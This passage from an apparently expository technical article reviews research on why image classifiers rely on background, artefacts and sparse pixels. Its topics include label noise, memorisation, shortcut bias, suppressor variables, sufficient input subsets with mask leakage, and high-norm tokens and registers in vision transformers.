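The object's ideal weight falls from $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$ to about 2.11. Now suppose someone sorted the pictures into folders by recorded label and exported each folder with slightly different software settings, leaving a trace in the corner that agrees with the recorded label 95% of the time. Wrong labels do not affect this agreement, because the settings depended on the folder, so the trace keeps its weight of 2.94. The network therefore follows the corner whenever the two conflict, whereas with clean labels it would have followed the object. In this example, the corner gets more weight than the object once slightly more than 4% of the labels are wrong.

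The resulting network would identify the true class in 86% of pictures, although it could reach 99% using the object alone. This loss would not show up on a test set with the same noise, where the corner rule would score 95% and the object rule 89.2%.

An artefact tied to the true class would not gain this advantage. For example, if somebody mislabelled some pictures after a photography session, the traces of that session would match the label less often, just as the object would. The effect of label noise on spurious focus therefore depends on when the artefact entered the pictures.

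### Memorising individual pictures

Networks can also fit wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of standard datasets with random ones, which left no general pattern to learn. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a small version of the Inception network still matched the random labels for 100% of its training pictures. Its accuracy on test pictures was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached between 86% and 89% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

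The researchers also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. They had learned the remaining regularities and memorised the exceptions. The networks also fitted the labels when each picture was replaced with random noise. Training began to make progress sooner on these images than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs from the same class.

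This requires little capacity. The same paper shows mathematically that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ pictures with $d$ values each. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

To memorise a mislabelled picture, a network needs details that distinguish that picture from others. If a photograph of an ordinary cat is labelled "dog", its ears and fur push the network toward "cat", because they resemble those in many correctly labelled cat pictures. The network therefore has to rely on details peculiar to that photograph, which could be an odd pose, a scratch on the lens or the grain of a plain wall. The experiments do not show where in the pictures the memorised details are, so the role of the background is an inference. The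 results with pure noise make it plausible, since they show that a network can memorise pictures that have no recognisable content.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation for individual pictures with the definition

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training set}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

where "correct" means agreement with the recorded label. A typical picture scores close to zero because the network would classify it correctly anyway. A mislabelled one can score close to one. Retraining the network without each picture in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared those that had seen a picture with those that had not. About 32% of the pictures scored 0.3 or more. They were a mixture of mislabelled pictures,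 outliers and rare but genuine examples, such as an unusual view of an object.

Memorising the rare examples was useful. Removing all pictures that scored at least 0.3 for memorisation lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random selection. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 ImageNet test pictures whose classification depended strongly on one memorised training picture, and the two pictures looked alike in most of the pairs they inspected. They attribute this to the long tail of rare variants in many real categories. A training algorithm cannot always distinguish the only example of a rare variant from a mistake, so it has to memorise both to do well.

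*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can still help a network learn a new set of pictures afterwards, although it can also hurt when the later layers have become too specialised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that the random-label experiments show that a network's size and design alone are usually not enough to predict how well it will generalise, not that networks cannot generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data so often does no harm.

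Because a network can memorise training pictures, a bright spot on plain background in a training picture's heatmap may relate only to that picture. A dataset artefact should produce similar effects across many pictures, including new ones from the same source.

### Features that are easy to learn

A network that can fit almost any labels could learn many different rules, and predictive value alone doesn't determine which one it learns. In the experiments in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), several cues predicted the label equally well, but the networks relied on some more than others, for example on colour more than orientation. The paper's explanation is that far more parameter settings implement simple cues than complicated ones, where a cue is simple if a short program can compute it.

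A network also learns a clue faster when the clue fills a larger region. Suppose a clue appears identically in $k$ pixels, each with its own weight. A training step changes all $k$ weights by the same amount, so the clue's total effect on the score grows $k$ times as fast as that of an equally predictive clue in one pixel. Once the network can classify most pictures correctly using the larger clue, the remaining error is smaller, so it learns other clues more slowly. In the example with the 90% object and the 95% corner, the initial slope for the object is $-0.40$, but it shrinks to $-0.076$ if the network learns the ideal corner weight first. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. In a simple weighted sum, the object feature still reaches its ideal weight, only later, but in a deep network, features learned early can also affect which features the network learns later.

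In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less predictive but more strongly represented in the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. With a shortcut that was correct 85% of the time and 64 times as strongly represented, the bias toward it grew with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear steps showed little bias.

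They found the same preference in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. A further experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, so a less predictive background would hardly affect an ideal classifier. But as the background became more predictive in training, ResNet-18 made many more errors on pictures where the background did not match the bird. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour reduced those errors.

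Hermann and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a very wide two-layer network with ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero, has this bias, while a linear network does not. If $a_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ appears in the input and $\mu_i$ measures how well it separates the classes, the ReLU network relies more on the feature with the larger product $a_i \mu_i$. By this formula, the network relies more on a feature that is right 85% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time once the first is about 1.24 times as strong as the second. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

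The cause is less settled. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that training two-layer networks from small initial weights can leave a few units controlling the network's behaviour. It also suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias toward simple features. But *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that this bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. It instead points to the margin, which is how far the training pictures lie on the correct side of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margin even after the network classifies every training picture correctly.

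A small calculation illustrates how this can favour a corner over a perfect object feature. Take 1,000 training pictures and a classifier that adds up weighted features. The object feature is always right and has a value of $\pm 1$, while the corner has a value of $\pm 3$ and is wrong in 50 pictures. Each picture also has a noise pattern of its own with a strength of 20. Maximising the margin is equivalent to giving every picture a score of at least 1 in the right direction with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Using the object alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. Using the corner requires a weight of $1/3$ plus a weight of 0.1 on the noise pattern of each exception, which gives

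$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + 50 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.61$$

The optimal solution mixes the two and reduces the sum to 0.36. In that solution, the corner contributes 0.55 to the score and the object 0.36. On a new picture, where the memorised noise patterns no longer help, the corner therefore determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree, even though the object feature has never been wrong.

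Research also suggests that gradient descent does not inevitably produce this preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph, both of which predict the label during training. Networks with ReLU relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two. When the researchers replaced ReLU with learned activation functions, they could steer the network toward either part, though this did not eliminate shortcuts. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found a bias toward simple functions even in untrained networks with random weights, and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU. Together with the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks in Hermann's experiments, these findings suggest that the network's design matters at least as much as the training algorithm.

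These findings apply more readily to some empty regions than to others. A black border is large, high in contrast and always in the same place, so a network can detect it by summing pixel values, whereas recognising the irregular edge of a mole takes several nonlinear steps. A difference of half a brightness level caused by a warm camera sensor may cover many pixels, but it is so faint that a network with a clear object to learn from might never use it, even if a classifier trained on blank crops can.

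### Empty regions that cancel noise

A network can also give weight to the background when it is unrelated to the label, if it helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Such an input is called a suppressor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain measurements. One channel records the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving both equally large weights even though the second contains none of the brain signal.

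Lighting can play the part of the heartbeat in a photograph. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of an object, which depends on its class $y = \pm 1$ and on the lighting $n$, and let $x_2$ be the brightness of a plain wall behind it:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Suppose $n$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, independent of the class. A classifier that sees only the object is right when the lighting doesn't reverse the sign of $x_1$, which happens in about 69% of pictures. With only the wall, it has to guess and is right 50% of the time. But $x_1 - x_2 = y$, so a classifier that subtracts the wall's brightness from the object's is always right. Training would find this rule even if the dataset had no faults. At first the slope of the loss with respect to the wall's weight is zero, because the wall's brightness is unrelated to the label. Once the network uses the object,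 its errors depend on the lighting, and it can use the wall's brightness to correct them.

Masking tests cannot distinguish such a wall from a shortcut. Setting the wall to a constant 0 lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 69%. Replacing it with a wall from another photograph lowers accuracy to about 64%, which is worse than using the object alone, because the classifier then subtracts the wrong lighting. Relying on a suppressor is therefore not always safe, but it works wherever the same lighting falls on the object and the wall.

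Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general two-feature case. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the ratio of the optimal weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets weight whenever the noise is correlated, and it can get more weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the other.

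Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Many common explanation methods fail that standard, including gradients, occlusion-like tests and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one image. Counterfactual images fail it too. In the lighting example, the smallest change that brings an object with $y = +1$ to the classifier's decision boundary darkens the object by 0.5 and brightens the wall by 0.5. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a feature like the wall's brightness in the real world would have no effect on the target.

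However, this standard concerns the data. Someone asking what the network depends on may want the explanation to highlight the wall, because covering the wall does change the predictions. The highlighting doesn't show that walls differ between the classes. A blank-crop test on the wall would help rule out such a difference, since its accuracy should be no better than the majority-class rate.

Even that check has a limit, because features that are useless individually can be informative together. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) constructs a case where the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Neither signal predicts the label alone, but both are essential, and a third input only removes noise from them. The paper's correction, PatternLocal, first approximates the network near one image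 by a weighted sum of the inputs. It then measures how strongly each input varies with that sum among similar training images. In the paper's example, this removes the third input from the explanation and keeps the other two, whereas LIME and plain gradients credit all three.

It is less clear how often photographs contain strong suppressors, since most of the evidence comes from constructed data. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) suggest lighting as a likely case. They create artificial images in which smooth background noise extends across the shapes to be classified, so nearby background pixels reveal part of the noise on the shape. The cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues provides weak evidence from real pictures. When the watermark appeared equally often in both classes, networks trained with it scored an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.871 for networks trained without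 it. The networks trained with the watermark may have learned to subtract it from the animal underneath, or to ignore that part of the picture.

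## How few pixels does a network need to be confident?

A network that can draw on many clues may not need most of the picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked up to 95% of the pixels in standard test photographs. Networks still classified what remained with high confidence, although people could barely recognise it. The researchers call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. In ImageNet photographs, the remaining pixels clustered along the borders. The MIT EECS news article *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes a classifier that is over 90% confident using mainly image borders. It is harder to establish whether networks normally rely on borders, because the result depends on how the researchers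 chose the pixels.

### Sufficient input subsets

Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to class $c$ for image $x$. For a set of pixels $S$, let $x_S$ be the same image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by a fill value, in this case the dataset average. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen confidence threshold, such as 0.99. The definition concerns what is enough for the prediction, which may differ from what the network used on the full image. One picture can have several sufficient subsets with no pixel in common.

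Nobody can check every combination of pixels, so Carter and colleagues used a procedure called backward selection:

1. Start with the full image and note the class $c$ that the network predicts.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and measure the confidence in $c$ each time.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
4. Repeat until every pixel is masked, recording the order.
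5. Starting from the blank image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore replaced steps 2 and 3 with a faster method, Batched Gradient SIS. If $M_i$ is 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, a single backward pass estimates the effect of masking every pixel:

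$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial M_i} = -\sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times input with the sign reversed, summed over the colour channels, with the gradient taken at the partly masked image. The method masks the 100 visible pixels where this quantity is highest, recalculates it, and repeats, which takes about 900 steps per photograph. The method still checks the network's actual output in the last step, so the subsets are always sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the exhaustive search.

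### Fifty-one pixels of a small photograph

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed an average of only 22 to 26 pixels to be 99% confident. Overconfidence explains little of this for ResNet18, because recalibrating its probabilities increased the average share of the image it needed only from 2.5% to 3.5%.

They then kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in each image (about 51) and set the rest to the fill value. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them.

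| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as the full photographs and were slightly more confident on average. New networks trained on the selected pixels could also classify test images, so Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

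Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked images. They were right on 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. Guessing would give 10%, and human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94%. The comparison favours the networks, because their responses determined which pixels the participants saw, but few people would consider these scattered pixels a reasonable basis for 99% confidence.

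The subsets also barely transferred between trained networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns can solve CIFAR-10 and each network learns its own. But if the patterns that make a subset sufficient are mostly specific to one network, it is odd that a new network can learn from such subsets almost perfectly.

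### Subset size, ensembles and input dropout

Since people did better with more pixels, Carter and colleagues use the size of the sufficient subset as a rough measure of overinterpretation. Correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had larger subsets than misclassified ones at every threshold. This was unexpected because the networks were less confident about the images they misclassified, so removing fewer pixels should have brought confidence down to the threshold and left larger subsets.

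Two changes, ensembling and input dropout, made the subsets larger. Ensembling averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Using five ResNet18 networks instead of one raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on the test set and from 75.1% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Input dropout blanks a random 20% of the pixels in both training and test images. It lowered ResNet18's ordinary test accuracy to 94.2% but raised its accuracy on the corrupted images to 80.4%.

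The gain on corrupted images is useful, but larger subsets are weak evidence that the decisions are more sensible. An ensemble is confident only when its members broadly agree, so its subset may combine several sets of equally meaningless pixels. Carter and colleagues describe both changes as partial remedies that cannot replace better training data.

### Can the choice of pixels reveal the answer?

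The search keeps whichever pixels support the predicted class, so their positions may depend on that class. If it tended to keep pixels at the top of the image for "ship" and at the bottom for "frog", a new network could learn to tell the classes apart from the positions alone, even if every visible pixel were painted white. This is called mask leakage. Choosing 51 of 1,024 positions can convey about 288 bits of information, far more than the 3.3 needed to name one of ten classes.

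*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates an extreme case with handwritten digits. An explanation method called L2X trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the digit from the selection. With a single pixel per image, the pair reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel cannot show the shape of a digit, so the selecting network had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Backward selection is not trained to encode the class for a second network, but if its selections happen to do so, a network trained on them could still learn the code.

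Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the contribution of the mask from that of the pixel values. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask, $x'$ the masked image and $I$ the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $I(x'; C \mid M)$ is the information about $C$ in the visible pixel values once the mask is known, and $I(C; M)$ is the information in the mask alone. The subtracted term is what the mask would add if the masked image were already known. With a constant fill value, the mask can be recovered from the image, so this term is zero and the information leaked by the mask, $I(C; M)$, counts in full.

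Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for masks from one gradient-based method, compared with 85% for full images. Leakage also distorted comparisons of explanation methods. The researchers ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when the gaps were filled with a constant value (a correlation of -0.01). Filling the gaps with a noisy average of neighbouring pixels, which hides the mask better, raised the correlation to 0.61. Later work, including *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), treats leakage as a known problem.

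To avoid giving away the label, Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class, so a subset from a misclassified image supports the wrong answer. However, ResNet18's prediction matches the label on 95% of test images, so a subset that reveals the prediction usually reveals the label too.

The original networks had trained only on full images, so they had no chance to associate mask shapes with classes. Their 92% to 95% accuracy on selected pixels is therefore not a product of retraining. But the search used those same networks to choose the pixels, which makes a high score almost inevitable. The researchers say their subsets differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, because the visible pixels are unmodified. The image as a whole is still heavily modified, however, and the arrangement of dots on a uniform background may itself influence the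 network.

Random subsets cannot leak the label, because the mask doesn't depend on the image. ResNet18's 51% accuracy on them therefore reflects only what it can learn from 51 scattered pixels. The 44-point gap between that and 95% could come from more informative pixels, leakage or both.

The researchers also trained each type of network on pixels chosen by the others. All six combinations worked, which they take as evidence that the patterns do not belong to a particular network. A leaked answer would carry over just as well, and the detailed results look more like leakage:

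| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 scores 92.5% on full photographs but 94.9% when it sees only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. Masking cannot add information about the photograph, but it can make ResNet18's predicted class easier to infer. ResNet20 most likely learned to infer that class from the positions of the visible pixels, their colours, or both.

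Training a network on the masks alone would measure how much the positions of the selected pixels contribute. Jethani and colleagues propose another check, EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on randomly masked images and then has it classify images from the selected pixels. Because the training masks are unrelated to the class, the evaluator cannot learn to infer the class from the positions of the kept pixels. The networks trained on random 5% subsets are similar to such an evaluator, but Carter and colleagues do not report testing them on the selected subsets.

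On ImageNet, the advantage of selected pixels is much smaller. Inception v3 reached 77.2% accuracy on full images, 71.4% when trained on selected 10% subsets and 64.5% when trained on random ones. Random pixels understandably do well, because 10% of such a photograph is about 8,940 pixels, as many as in a square thumbnail 95 pixels wide. When the correct class only had to be among Inception v3's five best guesses, random pixels did better than selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%. For ResNet50, selection added ten points to first-guess accuracy but only 1.4 to top-five accuracy. This would make sense if the selected pixels mostly convey the original network's single best guess.

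### Newer networks and different searches

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for small sets of pixels sufficient to reproduce a network's original answer. They tested 15 networks, including recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their program, ReX, hides combinations of large rectangles and repeatedly subdivides the ones that matter. It then restores pixels in order of estimated importance until the original answer returns. The average set covered between 5% of the image, for a version of ConvNeXt-V2, and 25%, for Inception-ResNet V2, so older networks are not the only ones that need few pixels.

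However, the size of the subset depends heavily on the search method. For Inception v3, ReX needed 23.9% of the image and Carter and colleagues needed 9.1%, even though ReX only had to preserve the top answer while Carter and colleagues required 90% confidence. Part of the difference may come from the images, since the 9.1% average covers only photographs that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence. Kelly and colleagues also found that misclassified images had slightly larger subsets, by 2.6% of the image area. This is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, so a small subset does not reliably indicate an error.

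Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing mask leakage in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. Their method adjusts a mask until a small part of the image preserves the network's output, and fills the rest with blurred and distorted versions of the same picture. For the evaluation, they kept the top 10% of pixels and replaced the others with the noisy neighbour average from Rong and colleagues. Without retraining, two vision transformers still gave the original class average probabilities of 74.2% and 76.3%. Small sufficient sets of pixels therefore do not depend entirely on a constant fill or a learned code.

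Both studies support the finding that different networks can use different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and found values between 0.14 and 0.30 for the best network of each type. Trędowicz and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a ConvNeXt and found that the shared area was about 12% of the combined area. Repeating their search on the same network gave 52% to 62%, so chance variation in the search explains only part of the disagreement. Neither study repeats the experiment of training new networks on the selected pixels.

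### The border pixels

The border finding comes from a map of where the sufficient subsets lay in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In a picture of a pizza, the subset followed the plate and table. In a picture of a giant panda it included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light it consisted of sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that Inception v3 relies heavily on the background.

The researchers' own CIFAR-10 experiments suggest caution in interpreting where the selected pixels lie. For ResNet20, the pixels were concentrated along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties. When masking any of several pixels had the same effect, a fixed rule decided which to remove, and that rule apparently left the bottom rows until last. After the researchers added tiny random numbers to break the ties, the selected pixels were concentrated near the centre instead.

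The search method also affects which pixels remain. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method produced subsets concentrated at the edges, but the exhaustive search on the same kinds of network did not. The ImageNet map relies on the gradient method alone. The two searches probably differ because gradients are largest and most erratic on the object. At each step the gradient method removes the pixels with the most positive values in the formula above, and many of these would lie on the object even if the object as a whole supports the class. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the pixels with the strongest gradients were often among the first removed. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReX sets nearly always lay inside or overlapped a human-drawn outline of the object, and the example masks from Trędowicz and colleagues mostly follow the object. These searches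 are biased too, since ReX starts from large rectangles and so probably favours compact areas.

Carter and colleagues reply that the search method does not affect whether a subset is sufficient, because each subset is checked against the network's output. They are right, so pixels near the border of an ImageNet photograph can be enough for a confident prediction when a constant colour replaces everything else. This does not show that the network uses those pixels when the object is visible, or that it would fail without them. Covering the border and leaving the centre visible would test this, but the study does not report such a test. It also does not report a blank-crop test on the same border strip from every photograph, which would show whether borders predict the label. The mask in that test could not leak the class, because it would be identical for all images.

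Even with a positive result, the borders would not be empty, since bamboo and sky are visible context with an understandable connection to the class. According to the MIT EECS article, in which Carter calls overinterpretation a dataset problem, networks might need to be trained on objects with an uninformative background. That background would need checking too, since the standard background of the NEC Animals dataset turned out to predict the label.

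## Why do vision transformers use plain background patches?

In vision transformers, plain background can also stand out because of how the network processes an image, whatever the dataset contains.

A typical vision transformer divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. The list of numbers for each patch is called a token, and it includes a position embedding, which encodes where the patch was. Most designs also include a class token, which belongs to no part of the picture and collects the summary used for classification. After the attention step in each layer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. For attention, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token $i$. The token then receives

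$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. An attention map usually shows the weights $\alpha$ that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer. A large weight does not establish reliance, partly because the value matters too. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than the 0.2 from a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 4.

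### High-norm tokens and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norm, or vector length, of tokens at the output of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest had them.

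Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. Patches that later acquired high norms were unusually similar to their neighbours, as in a stretch of clear sky. They were also more common toward the edges of the picture, which the researchers attributed to people placing the subject in the middle. Their distribution also had vertical stripes, which the researchers linked to the way the original code resized the position embeddings.

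They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read information from single tokens. A probe identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. Probes also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens did better when a probe predicted the class of the whole image from one randomly chosen token. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary tokens and 79.1% with high-norm tokens, compared with 87.3% for the class token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with 65.8% for ordinary tokens and 69.0% for high-norm tokens.

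Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, a network with other tokens available for this purpose should stop reusing the patch tokens. To test this, they trained new networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values and are discarded at the end. The high norms moved from the patches to the registers. One register was enough to remove the artefacts from the attention maps, and the standard choice of four increased computation by less than 2%.

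Adding registers hardly changed classification accuracy, but it made objects easier to locate with some models. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, a method that finds objects from a network's internal features located 35.3% of them correctly using DINOv2 without registers and 55.4% with registers. Registers also improved the results with DeiT-III, a transformer trained on class labels. With OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

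### The neurons behind the high norms

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to move high-norm tokens without retraining the network. They tracked the largest patch norm through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and saw it jump after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the affected patches. (A neuron here is a single unit of an MLP, with one activation per token.)

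The researchers averaged each neuron's activation at high-norm positions in the layers before the jump and selected the ten neurons with the highest averages to edit. As the network ran, they copied each selected neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. The same edit on random neurons had little effect, even with equally high activations. They found similar neurons in a large DINOv2 model.

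Researchers could also move the high norm from background patches to an extra token outside the picture, which started as all zeros. This "test-time register" left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. In DINOv2, it raised the object-finding score on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers.

One further experiment casts doubt on the storage explanation. When Jiang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero without moving their activations anywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 55.6%. They then added a fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$ to each attention calculation, using averages of the test-time register over 1,000 pictures:

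$$z_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j + e^{\,q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} + e^{\,q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Accuracy returned to 71.3%. Since $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every picture, they cannot store information about any particular picture. For this network and task, the high-norm tokens seem to matter mainly as a place for attention to go.

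A network may need somewhere to put attention that adds almost nothing to the output, because attention weights have to sum to one even when no patch contains anything useful for that step. If a high-norm token normally takes 60% of the weight and returns almost nothing, removing it multiplies every other weight by 2.5, and later layers receive a much stronger signal than they did in training. Darcet and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's high-norm patches were visible in its keys and queries but not in its values, which fits this explanation. The explanation may be incomplete for DINOv2, where Jiang and colleagues merged four trained registers into one and reproduced their effect only approximately (cosine similarity 0.83).

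### Which of the original claims held

Darcet and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on one very large DINOv2 model. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on that model and others, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that progressively merge patches. In each network, they counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm.

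| Network | Class, ordinary token | Class, high-norm token | Position, ordinary token | Position, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT-III-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| DINOv2-S (smallest) | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 100% |

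In the three standard transformers with clear high-norm tokens (DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M), these tokens held whole-image information and lay mostly on patches that resembled their neighbours. The loss of local detail was less consistent. Pixel reconstruction was worse from high-norm tokens than from other tokens in all three networks, but only DINOv2-G clearly lost information about position. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe predicted the exact position correctly slightly more often from high-norm tokens, although its average error was larger.

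Model size is a poor predictor of whether a vision transformer produces high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, although *Beyond Semantics* (2026) still describes them as a behaviour of large vision transformers. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The base version of DINOv2 and the original DINO had none.

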